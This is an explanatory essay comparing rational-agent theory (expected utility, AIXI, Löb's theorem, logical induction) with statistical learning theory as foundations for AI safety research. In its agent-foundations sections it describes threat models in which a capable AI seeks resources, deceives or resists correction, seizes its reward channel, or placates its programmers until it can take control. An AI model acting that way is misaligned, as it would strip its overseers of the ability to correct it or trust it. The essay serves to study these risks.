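# Rational-agent models or statistical learning theory as a basis for designing safe AI

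## The two kinds of theory and the question between them

Research on safe AI aims for systems that do what their designers and users want, and that keep doing so as they become more capable. Much of this research is experimental, but some is mathematical and needs a general description of an AI system from which researchers can deduce how it will behave. Researchers have taken such descriptions from two theories. The theory of rational agents, which developed in economics, philosophy and logic, describes a system by its beliefs and preferences. Statistical learning theory, a branch of statistics and computer science, describes it as a rule fitted to a sample of data, and deals with how well such a rule will do on data outside the sample.

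Both theories predate today's AI by decades. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their theorem about rational preference in the 1940s, and Leslie Valiant introduced his model of learning in 1984. The dispute is over which theory should guide the design of safe systems. Those who start from rational agents want to know what a very capable system would do before anyone builds one, so they study ideal agents, which mathematicians can analyze in advance. Their critics reply that engineers make AI systems by training them on data, and that the failures to worry about come from training. A reader needs a few definitions and two theorems to judge between them.

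### Preferences, beliefs and expected utility

A rational-agent model is a description of a system as having beliefs and preferences and choosing the action that serves its preferences best given its beliefs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with an agent that ranks lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. (A certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize.) They put four conditions, or axioms, on the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has them in symbols; in words they are:

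- Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds at least one to be as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then a lottery with B as a prize is at least as good as the same lottery with A in B's place, whatever the other prize and whatever the odds.

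Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking meets all four conditions if and only if some utility function reproduces it. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. It reproduces the ranking if ordering the lotteries by expected utility gives the agent's own order. A lottery's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

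Suppose an agent assigns utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 to three outcomes A, B and C. It can have B for certain, or a ticket that gives a 70% chance of A and otherwise C. The ticket has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, against 0.6 for B, so the agent takes the ticket. With a 50% chance of A it would keep B, and at 60% it would be indifferent. B has a utility of 0.6 because that is the chance of A at which the agent is indifferent, and continuity guarantees that such a chance exists.

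The scale is arbitrary. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok then gets 3/4 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the traveller's choices are the same either way. For the same reason, one cannot add or compare two people's utilities without a further assumption, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to give a machine the utility function of a whole society.

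The theorem implies only that the agent's choices look from outside as though it calculates, whether or not it does. It also places no limit on what the agent may want, so a system that values only the number of stamps in a warehouse can meet all four axioms as well as a benevolent one can. Nor does the theorem show that a capable agent has to meet them. To argue that it does, defenders of transitivity usually turn to the money pump, a series of trades in which an agent with circular preferences pays to end up where it began.

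Each axiom has its doubters. Completeness requires a rational agent to be able to compare any two outcomes, such as a world in which two more people learn to read and one in which two more people live to sixty, and some doubt that rationality demands this. Continuity implies that a rational agent would accept some sufficiently small risk of death for ten dollars. Some people reject this because they would accept no such risk, but the encyclopedia notes that they would probably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

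The best-known problem with the independence axiom comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. One ticket is drawn from a hundred. People are offered either $2,400 for certain or a draw in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many take the certain money. They are then offered either a draw in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 or one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with nothing on the rest. Many now prefer the chance of $2,500. The two choices differ only in 66 tickets, which pay $2,400 under both options in the first choice and nothing under both options in the second. Under independence those tickets should make no difference, so no utility function fits both preferences. Decision theorists still disagree about whether the fault lies with the people or with the axiom. Either way, the theory describes people imperfectly. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade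 and colleagues, 2026) sums up decades of behavioural research in which human judgement departs from expected utility through rules of thumb, biases and shifts of emotion.

Outside casinos, the probabilities of outcomes are seldom known. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have weather statistics for the region, but she must judge for herself how far they apply to that day. Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in 1954. He derived both a utility function and a probability function from a longer list of axioms about preferences among acts. An observer could therefore, in principle, infer an agent's beliefs as well as its desires from its choices.

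Beliefs in this sense are probabilities, and an agent revises them by Bayesian updating. It starts with a prior, which is the probability of each hypothesis before the evidence. When it observes something, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or loaded to land heads 90% of the time. It then sees three heads in three tosses. The probability of this is 0.125 if the coin is fair and 0.729 if it is loaded, so the agent's probability that the coin is loaded rises from 50% to about 85%.

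AIXI takes these ideas to their limit. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, and in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) he describes an agent that interacts with an environment in cycles: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. If the agent knew the probabilities of the environment's responses, the best policy would by definition be the one with the highest expected total reward, and the agent would only have to compute it. Since it does not know them, AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce. It gives simpler environments more prior weight, so that ten extra bits in the shortest program for an environment cut its weight by a factor of about a thousand. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the resulting mixture. Genewein, Franklin and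 colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that curiosity follows from this rule, because an action that resolves a useful uncertainty has a high expected reward. They also specify that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with those weights, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment. AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can run it. Hutter's cut-down version, which outperforms any agent limited to running time t and program length l, needs computing time of the order of t × 2^l. For programs of a hundred bits, 2^l is already about 10^30.

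### Learning from a sample

Statistical learning theory starts from much less. The learner has a set of examples, each an input with its correct label, such as an email marked as spam or not spam. Kandasamy, Thampakkul and Pence (2024), in *PAC Learning and ERM*, set out the standard vocabulary for the case with two labels. A hypothesis is any rule that gives a label to every possible input. The hypothesis class, H, is the set of rules the learner may choose from. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is; the simplest is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The training error of a rule is its average loss on the examples. Its true error is its expected loss on a new example from the same source, which under the simplest loss is the probability that the rule labels that example wrongly.

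The learner can compute the training error. The true error is what matters, but nobody can compute it because the probability distribution that the examples come from is unknown. A rule that memorised the sample and guessed on everything else would have a training error of zero but be useless on new cases. Generalisation means carrying success on the training cases over to new ones. The aim of the theory is to find conditions under which a low training error is good evidence of a low true error.

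Valiant's definition of success allows for two kinds of shortfall. The sample may be unrepresentative by bad luck, so the guarantee can hold only with high probability. A finite sample is also unlikely to settle every detail, so the learned rule may be slightly wrong. The definition is therefore called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A hypothesis class H is PAC-learnable if some algorithm, given enough independent examples, returns a rule whose true error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of examples needed may depend on ε and δ but not on the distribution, which the learner does not know. The basic definition also assumes that some rule in H labels every case correctly, which is known as the realizable case.

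For a finite class in the realizable case, a learner that picks any rule with no mistakes on the sample achieves this if the number of examples, m, satisfies

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of rules in the class and ln is the natural logarithm. The proof is short enough for a blackboard, and the University of Illinois' *PAC Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gets through it in five sentences. Call a rule bad if its true error is above ε. A bad rule gets a random example right with a probability below 1 − ε, and so gets m independent examples right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m. There are at most |H| bad rules. The chance that even one of them survives the whole sample is therefore at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is no more than |H|e^(−εm). Require this to be at most δ, solve for m, and the bound drops out.

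For example, if each rule consists of twenty yes-or-no settings, there are 2^20 rules, a little over a million, and ln|H| is 13.86. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is 3.00, and the sum of the two logarithms divided by ε is about 1,686. So 1,686 examples are enough to be 95% sure of picking a rule that will be wrong on at most 1% of new cases. Because the number of examples depends only on the logarithm of the number of rules, doubling the number of rules adds only about 70 examples. Halving ε doubles the number of examples needed.

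If no rule in the class is perfect, the learner can still choose the rule with the lowest training error and hope to come close to the best rule available. This is called the agnostic case, and it requires more examples because the number needed grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. With the same million rules and the same δ, it takes about 87,760 examples, roughly fifty times as many as before, to make sure that the training error of every rule lies within one percentage point of its true error.

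In this simple form the bound also becomes very loose for large systems. An image classifier with ten million weights, each stored in 32 bits, is one of 2^320,000,000 possible rules, and at ε = 0.01 the formula gives about 22 billion labelled images, far more than engineers use for networks of that size. Learning theorists can replace ln|H| with other measures of a class's richness, such as the VC dimension, which also works for infinite classes. But all of these results assume that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) list this condition beside the theory's chief attraction, which is that the model works for any distribution.

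### Learning while acting

In the PAC setting, the learner receives a batch of examples that it cannot influence. A system that acts while it learns needs a different measure of performance, because its mistakes reduce its reward along the way. Regret is the reward a learner loses compared with a policy that knew the true environment from the start. For example, if two slot machines pay out a dollar with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, a gambler who knows this plays only the better machine. A gambler who doesn't know might try each a hundred times, which costs her ten dollars on average because each play on the worse machine loses an expected ten cents. If she then settles on the better machine, her regret stops growing and becomes negligible when averaged over a million further plays. If bad luck in the trial leads her to choose the worse machine, she keeps losing an average of ten cents per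 play for as long as she uses it. A good learning algorithm is one whose regret per play shrinks towards zero.

A related measure, used in online learning, does not assume a fixed distribution. The forum post *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* describes a setting in which the algorithm makes a prediction and sees the right answer before the next case, and an adversary may choose the answers. Even then, for some hypothesis classes, the algorithm's total loss stays close to that of the best hypothesis in the class. The guarantee limits how many mistakes the algorithm makes but not when it makes them, so one may fall on a decision that matters more than all the others combined.

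Realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses a learner can consider, also applies to agents that act. For a Bayesian agent, it means that the agent gives the real environment a nonzero prior probability. Alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy explained in an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast that when the assumption holds, theorems guarantee that the agent's predictions converge to what actually happens. When it fails, there is in general no guarantee. She expects it to fail because the world is more complicated than any model an agent could hold. The agent is also part of the world, and because it has to compute with all its hypotheses, it must be more complex than they are, which makes it, she said, "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space".

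AIXI has this problem too. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, but AIXI is not itself computable, so they exclude any world that contains AIXI or a second AIXI. Genewein and colleagues count this among the theory's main defects, though they point to a recent extension in which the agent can reason about others of its kind. Even including the true hypothesis in the prior may not be enough. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts an example by Jan Leike and Hutter in which the prior is dogmatic: the agent is nearly certain that if it ever departs from some arbitrary policy, the environment will give it zero reward forever. The agent therefore sticks to the policy, however poor, and unlike the slot-machine player, who tried each machine a hundred times, it never collects the evidence that would prove it wrong.

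### What each theory is for

Suppose a firm trains a mail filter that either deletes a message or keeps it. With 1,686 labeled messages and the assumptions above, the firm can be 95% confident that the filter will misjudge at most one message in a hundred, as long as the kind of mail it receives stays the same. The bound does not specify which messages the filter will misjudge. Under the simplest loss, deleting a job offer counts as much as keeping an advertisement.

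Expected utility gives a spam filter a rule for when to delete a message. Suppose the user considers losing a genuine message 99 times as bad as finding a piece of spam in the inbox. Deleting a message then has the higher expected utility only if the probability that it is spam is above 99%. But decision theory takes that probability as given. It doesn't explain how a filter could get a trustworthy estimate of it from only a sample of mail.

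Rational-agent theory is about what an ideal agent would choose, given what it believes and wants, while learning theory is about how a trained system will do on new cases, given how it did on old ones. Because they are about different things, a result in one can hardly refute a result in the other.

The two kinds of theory overlap considerably, however. Statistical decision theory scores a rule by its expected loss, and the loss can be defined in any way. If the mail filter's loss is 99 for a lost message and 1 for surviving spam, minimising its expected loss is the same as maximising the user's expected utility, because the loss is that utility with the sign reversed. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting and collecting rewards, the agent has a goal, as in decision theory, and starts out ignorant of its environment, as in learning theory. Regret measures how much reward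 the agent misses because of that ignorance. Hutter presents AIXI as a reinforcement learner and shows how to treat supervised learning, which is learning from labelled examples, as a special case of its task. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large language model to predict text can be viewed as a rough but feasible approximation of the universal prediction inside AIXI.

Even where the theories overlap, they treat ignorance differently. A Bayesian agent is optimal on average under its own prior, so the assurance is only as good as that prior. A PAC guarantee needs no prior and holds for every distribution that meets its conditions, but someone has to choose a manageable class of rules beforehand, and new cases have to come from the same distribution as the training cases. Which is safer to rely on depends a good deal on whether one is more worried about how a system behaves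 in familiar circumstances or in unfamiliar ones.

Neither theory provides the goal. Hutter remarks that, except in special cases, we know neither the utility function nor the environment in advance. His construction handles the unknown environment by averaging over all environments, but the reward comes from outside the theory, ultimately from people, as does the loss function in learning theory. An agent that perfectly maximises the wrong utility function is therefore a success by the standard of its theory, as is a classifier with a tiny true error on the wrong labels.

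### Four positions

The dispute is over which theory to use as a basis for designing safe AI, and the positions don't divide simply into two camps. Hardly anyone involved rejects the theorems.

Researchers in agent foundations, many of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, hold that decision theory and logic are the right foundation, because a highly capable AI will reason and make choices, and its reasoning has to cover its own program and its own place in the world. Kosoy and others keep the agent and its utility function but replace logic with learning theory. They want proofs that an agent will have low regret even where realizability fails, and Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a framework called infra-Bayesianism for this purpose. A third group treats alignment itself as a generalisation problem, in which what people want must be learned from a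 limited set of examples. One proposal of this kind, Aligned-PAC, takes its name from Valiant's definition. Those who draw on cognitive science doubt that either an ideal chooser or a fitted rule describes the minds involved well. They would rather model people, and AI systems too, as making the best use they can of limited time, memory and computation.

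## The case for decision theory and logic as foundations

Agent foundations developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that turned to full-time technical research in 2013. The argument for it starts from a point made by Soares and Fallenstein (2014) in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A system much smarter than people would therefore tend to seek resources that people are using, and would have reason to deceive or resist anyone who tried to correct it. Engineers normally learn from a failure and repair the machine, but nobody might be able to repair such a system after its first serious failure.

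### Why theory should come first

Testing helps, but MIRI doubted that any amount of it would be enough. Its favourite illustration is a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by variation and selection, to design an oscillating circuit. One of the resulting circuits lacked the capacitors that a human designer would have used. Instead, it used tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. As MIRI pointed out in 2015, tests on a simulated board would not have revealed this, because nobody would have thought to simulate radio reception. A more powerful search can find stranger solutions, so confidence in its results has to come partly from understanding how it works.

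Soares and Fallenstein divide that understanding into two parts: knowing exactly what problem a system is supposed to solve, and knowing why a particular design will solve it. Researchers can start defining the problem now, before there is a design to explain. In the chess example they give, Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to be a hoax, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last and no move in chess does. The Turk was a hoax, but Poe was wrong that a machine couldn't play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon showed that a computer could in principle play perfectly by searching the tree of all possible continuations and working back from the end. No computer can search the whole tree, and Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion until 46 years later, but practical chess programs rely on Shannon's concepts.

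MIRI wanted the equivalent for general intelligence. Chess is a convenient precedent, and Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that in many fields people built working machines before they had the theory. They claim only that building first is too dangerous when a mistake can kill people.

To find the missing concepts, MIRI's researchers asked what they would still be unable to do if the task were far easier, for instance if they had a computer the size of Jupiter. They then kept the problems that mathematicians could work on immediately, that ordinary AI research would probably neglect, and that people could not safely leave to an AI. People might well let a future AI improve computer vision, but it would be less safe to rely on it to work out how to make AI trustworthy, since it may have reasons to mislead them.

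### Four problems that AIXI leaves open

AIXI shows how to solve any reinforcement learning problem given unlimited computing power, so it is a natural place to look for what is still missing. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a later survey of MIRI's research problems, compares AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and touches only the controller, and he can hold every possible game in his head. Its other character, Emmy, lives in the real world. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, and has to think about herself as part of it.

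Suppose we want an AI to fill the universe with diamond, meaning carbon atoms that each bond to four others. We cannot give AIXI this goal, because it maximises a reward that arrives through its input channel. Its hypotheses are programs that predict observations and rewards, and it does not search them for representations of atoms. A programmer could send a reward for every diamond that appears on a camera, but the plan with the highest expected reward would probably be to seize the channel and set the reward to its maximum. Soares and Fallenstein expect that punishing such attempts would only teach the agent to placate its programmers until it could take control. An agent that pursued diamond itself would need a model of the world in which it could locate carbon atoms, and it would have to keep locating them after learning that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. In 2015 nobody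 knew how to write such a program, even for a Jupiter-sized computer.

The other problem with AIXI's world-models is that they leave out AIXI itself. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes how this affects AIXI's predictions from how it affects its actions. The total loss of its predictions still exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a fixed amount, which depends on that predictor's weight in the prior. There is no comparable result for its actions, and the known proofs that AIXI or a variant of it acts well all assume realizability.

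Choosing an action is the second problem. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures and compare the results of different presses. Emmy will take only one action, and she can't observe what would have happened if she had taken another. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that uses standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and defects, although the copy is bound to make the same move. Adding a rule that identical copies act alike might fix this case, but it isn't clear how the rule would apply if the copy's program were in a different language or made the same choice only 98% of the time. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, handles many such cases by having the agent do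 whatever it would have committed itself to beforehand. This works only if the agent could foresee every situation at that earlier point, which Emmy can't.

The third problem is logical uncertainty. A real agent may know a program but lack the time to run it, and so be unsure what it will output. AIXI may be unsure which program generates its world, but it is never unsure what a given program will output. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty of this kind, because it requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has not calculated the digit.

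Finally, AIXI never changes, whereas an advanced AI might rewrite itself or build a successor. The safety of the new system would then depend on the original system's judgement. The original cannot check what its successor would do in every situation, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. It has to trust the successor on general grounds. MIRI's researchers called this reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and it led them to a theorem of logic.

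### Löb's theorem and the problem of self-trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents, which approve further ones, like a repeating pattern of tiles. In a simple example, a parent agent acts only when it can prove from a fixed set of axioms that the action is safe, and it is considering whether to build a faster successor that will follow the same rule with the same axioms. The parent cannot foresee the successor's actions, but it knows that the successor will prove each one safe before taking it. To approve the successor, the parent must be able to infer that an action is safe from the existence of a proof that it is safe. It therefore needs to prove, for every statement φ of the form "this action is safe", that if φ is provable then φ is true.

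Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out for any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, even though it seems to be no more than ordinary confidence in one's own reasoning. If the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then they already prove φ. The parent can therefore trust the successor's proof of φ only when it could prove φ itself, in which case it doesn't need that trust. The designers also can't give the parent a general axiom of self-trust. Applied to the statement 0 = 1, the axiom would yield "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem the parent could then prove that 0 = 1.

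The proof of the theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ". Let S be the sentence "if S is provable, then φ".

1. If S is provable, then so is the fact that S is provable, and putting the two together gives a proof of φ.
2. By assumption, if φ is provable, then φ.
3. So if S is provable, then φ. This is S itself, and the axioms have just proved it.
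4. Since S is provable, φ follows.

The parent can get around the obstacle if its axioms are strong enough to prove that its successor's weaker axioms are sound. The successor must then give its own successor weaker axioms still. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built machinery for such a chain in HOL, a system for checking proofs by computer. An academic explains the scheme in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), which the American grant-maker published after assessing MIRI's work. A program that can survive n rounds of replacement approves a version that can survive n − 1, and so on. The chain can be as long as one likes, but it always ends.

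Löb's theorem can also make an agent choose wrongly in a very simple case. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. The agent knows its own program. It spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. The agent would find any proof of the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0", and would then take the $5. That would make the statement true, because the agent would not have taken the $10, and logic counts any "if" sentence as true when its condition is false. The axioms are strong enough to show all this, so they prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, they therefore prove the statement itself, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

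Searching for short proofs first protects the agent in this case but not in more complicated worlds, where the misleading proof may be shorter. Another remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random to learn what happens, but it may learn the wrong lesson. For example, if an employer can predict a guard's habits, a guard might gain from a single unpredictable theft, but one with a policy of stealing would never be hired.

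### What logical induction guarantees

MIRI's best-known result deals with logical uncertainty. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe an algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day, while a slow process turns out theorems. They treat the probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a reasoner that gives the sentence a probability of 50% will buy or sell shares at 50 cents. An algorithm is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with an efficient strategy and a limit on how much it can risk can make unlimited profits from these prices. (Efficient here means that the computing time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.)

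This relaxes an older standard. A classic argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Garrabrant and colleagues ask for protection only against bettors who calculate efficiently. A reasoner can meet this weaker standard without knowing theorems that it has had no time to prove.

Suppose the reasoner values a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7 at 15 cents, for digits too far along to compute in time. A trader sells it one share for each such digit. If a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7s, the trader collects 15 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average. The trader makes about $500 on ten thousand digits and can continue indefinitely. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way forever, so its price must approach 10 cents. If there were an efficient way to predict the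 digits, some trader could exploit that too, and the prices would have to reflect it.

MIRI's *New paper* (2016) lists other consequences of the same criterion. If a mathematician's conjectures keep turning out to be true, a logical inductor will start giving them high probabilities long before it can check them. It can also handle sentences about itself, such as "my price on day n is below 50 cents". Traders would buy if the price were clearly below 50 cents, since the sentence would then be true, and sell if it were clearly above. The price therefore settles extremely close to 50 cents, and no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on. The inductor also gives φ a high probability conditional on its own later probability for φ being high, even if its current probability for φ is low. This is a probabilistic form of the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out for the parent agent,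 but it concerns the reasoner's own later beliefs and doesn't prove that a successor is safe.

Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call the algorithm impractical. It wastes computing power and has no method for choosing which questions to work on. Its guarantees hold in the limit, or with poor bounds on how long they take to apply, so after ten thousand digits of π the price may still be 15 cents. The result also owes as much to learning theory as to logic. A logical inductor does well relative to a class of rivals, much as an online learner keeps its loss close to that of the best hypothesis in its class. Kosoy later built on the learning theory without the logic.

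### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI and had twelve people review MIRI's recent work. Four were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. The others were seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The work on logical induction was still unpublished, so the outside reviewers didn't see it. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, assessed it from a presentation.

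The reviewers admired Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, and one guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. They found most of the other work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress.

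Several of the objections concerned inductive coherence, a forerunner of logical induction. One professor noted that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. A doubly exponential function such as 2^(2^n) is about 4 billion when n is 5 and has over 300 digits when n is 10. The professor also suspected that no program could determine how close a given estimate was to its final value, which would leave a decision-maker with a deadline unable to use it.

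An adviser questioned the link with safety, arguing that a system that misses many patterns may still be safe if it measures its own uncertainty accurately, while one that satisfies MIRI's condition may treat a falsehood as certain for an arbitrarily long, though finite, time. This adviser would rather have studied a working program such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player. AlphaGo estimates its chance of winning from each position, and researchers can check whether those estimates are consistent. If it rates one position as a win, it should also rate as a win any position from which it can move to that one. As a model of useful research, the adviser cited work on Q-learning, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that systematically overestimates the value of its options. Researchers identified the bias, devised a version without it, and improved the performance of modern systems.

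Others doubted that the problem would arise. They expected advanced AI to reason mostly by rules of thumb and use proofs only occasionally, as people do, in which case Löb's theorem would hardly matter.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, conceded much of this. He too thought that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be based on logic. He wanted to understand how to reason well without being able to work out everything that follows from what one knows. Logic was the best mathematical tool for stating claims like "this program outputs 7", so it offered the simplest setting for studying the question. He was not concerned about the running time, since earlier ideals of inductive reasoning were not computable at all. He argued that rules of thumb probably won't work well if they approximate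 a method that wouldn't work.

Soares traced the remaining disagreement to two beliefs. He thought a very capable AI would be much harder to align without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. In a summary of the dispute that year, MIRI described itself as relatively pessimistic about aligning advanced AI unless researchers found approaches more principled than the machine learning of the time. The advisers strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading systems are products of deep learning, so the advisers have been right so far about which kind of AI would come first. Researchers still disagree about how hard such systems are to align without better theory.

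Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI then published "Logical Induction", which an outstanding machine learning researcher reviewed very favourably. Largely because of this review, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended a further $3.75 million over three years. Its advisers were still sceptical on balance, but it now saw a more robust case that the research had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable.

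### Dewey's doubts and the argument over AlphaGo

In 2017, after spending about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, Dewey agreed that AIXI was an unsatisfying account of how an AI should reason. He also agreed that people should worry about any advanced AI whose workings nobody could describe well enough to be confident in it. But he gave only about a 25% chance that MIRI's work would apply to early advanced systems. He put the chance that it would help significantly at about 20% if it reached maturity and little other alignment research took place, and at about 10% once he took other research into account. He was about 75% confident that it was more promising to study how to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

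Dewey's best evidence was historical. MIRI's researchers hoped to describe good reasoning completely, from axioms, but he could find no case in which anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI, one such description, had been available for 17 years. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that it had inspired their work, but MIRI was hoping for much more than that.

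Soares replied that AIXI had added little because the field already used its ingredients, such as tree search and a preference for simple hypotheses. He thought Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents. But each supplied a theory of one aspect of a system, such as computation or uncertainty, rather than of a whole agent, so they support work on logical uncertainty more than the hope of a complete theory. Soares also stressed how long an early design mistake can last. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers are still dealing with the resulting security holes.

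Dewey favoured keeping MIRI's research at about its existing scale, because few other funders would support it and he considered a 10% chance of significant help with such a serious problem to be enough.

Another machine learning researcher, explaining why they were not switching to decision theory, argued that updateless decision theory and logical induction had little to do with understanding AlphaGo or OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2. A defender of MIRI's approach agreed, but pointed out that probability theory, game theory and older decision theory had a great deal to do with building such programs, and suggested that the new theory might one day be as useful. The researcher accepted this as a fair test of the new theory, but expected it to fail if powerful AI came soon. AlphaGo gives some support to both of them, because it searches a tree of moves, which is Shannon's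 idea, but judges positions with neural networks that learned from games.

The sceptic suspected that the main disagreement with MIRI was about how to make the first powerful systems safe. The sceptic expected these systems to be only somewhat more capable than people, and thought that direct work on machine learning methods would be enough to make them safe. Those systems could then help to solve the problems of agent foundations before anyone built something far more capable. Soares and Fallenstein thought this kind of delegation was risky, arguing that people cannot safely hand over a task before they understand what it is. The plan therefore depends on whether people can recognise a good theory of reasoning when an AI presents one. They seem more likely to manage this with a theorem than with a definition.

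### From proofs to probabilities

By May 2016, MIRI had already announced a second agenda, on machine learning, alongside the original one. The case for the original agenda also became more modest. *Embedded Agency* argues that the $5 puzzle matters because it exposes a confusion about what it means to choose, even when the agent knows everything about its world and only has to pick the larger sum. It does not predict that intelligent machines will actually take the $5.

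Researchers continue to work on self-trust, now using probability instead of proof. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. In 2016, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers also expected principled probabilistic reasoners to avoid the obstacle, and Soares agreed. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent will preserve its own properties in its successors. Using several versions of updateless decision theory, they sketch some basic results showing such trust for agents that maximise expected utility.

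## The case for learning theory as the theory of rational agents

Vanessa Kosoy shares much of MIRI's outlook. She wants a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, starts from AIXI and its defects, and keeps the utility function. She doubts that tests alone can make an AI safe, because without a theory nobody can tell whether the results will carry over to new domains or larger systems. But she thinks logic was the wrong place to begin. Her alternative, the learning-theoretic agenda, dates from 2018. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) gives an updated account of it.

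Kosoy once drew four contrasts between learning theory and the logical approach. First, researchers who use logic tend to start with a model of the agent, such as a program that acts only when it can prove an action safe. Learning theorists start with a desideratum, a precise statement of what they want from any agent, and then look for an algorithm that satisfies it. Kosoy trusts starting with a desideratum more because people can say what an intelligent agent is but can only speculate about how one works inside. Second, learning theory makes it natural to ask how much computing an agent needs, while many of the logical models are uncomputable. Third, learning theory deals with finite or observable things, such as a record of actions and rewards. Logicians often reason about infinite objects that no agent could observe or construct, which she regards as a philosophical error. Fourth, learning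 theory puts induction from experience ahead of deduction from axioms.

### Average cases and worst cases

AIXI earns the highest possible reward on average over its prior. Kosoy wants a guarantee that in each environment in some class, the agent's regret will eventually be small compared with the time it has spent there. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee frequentist. The difference matters because a policy could be perfect in environments that make up 99% of the prior and useless in the rest. Its average would be excellent, but it would fail if the real environment were one of the rest.

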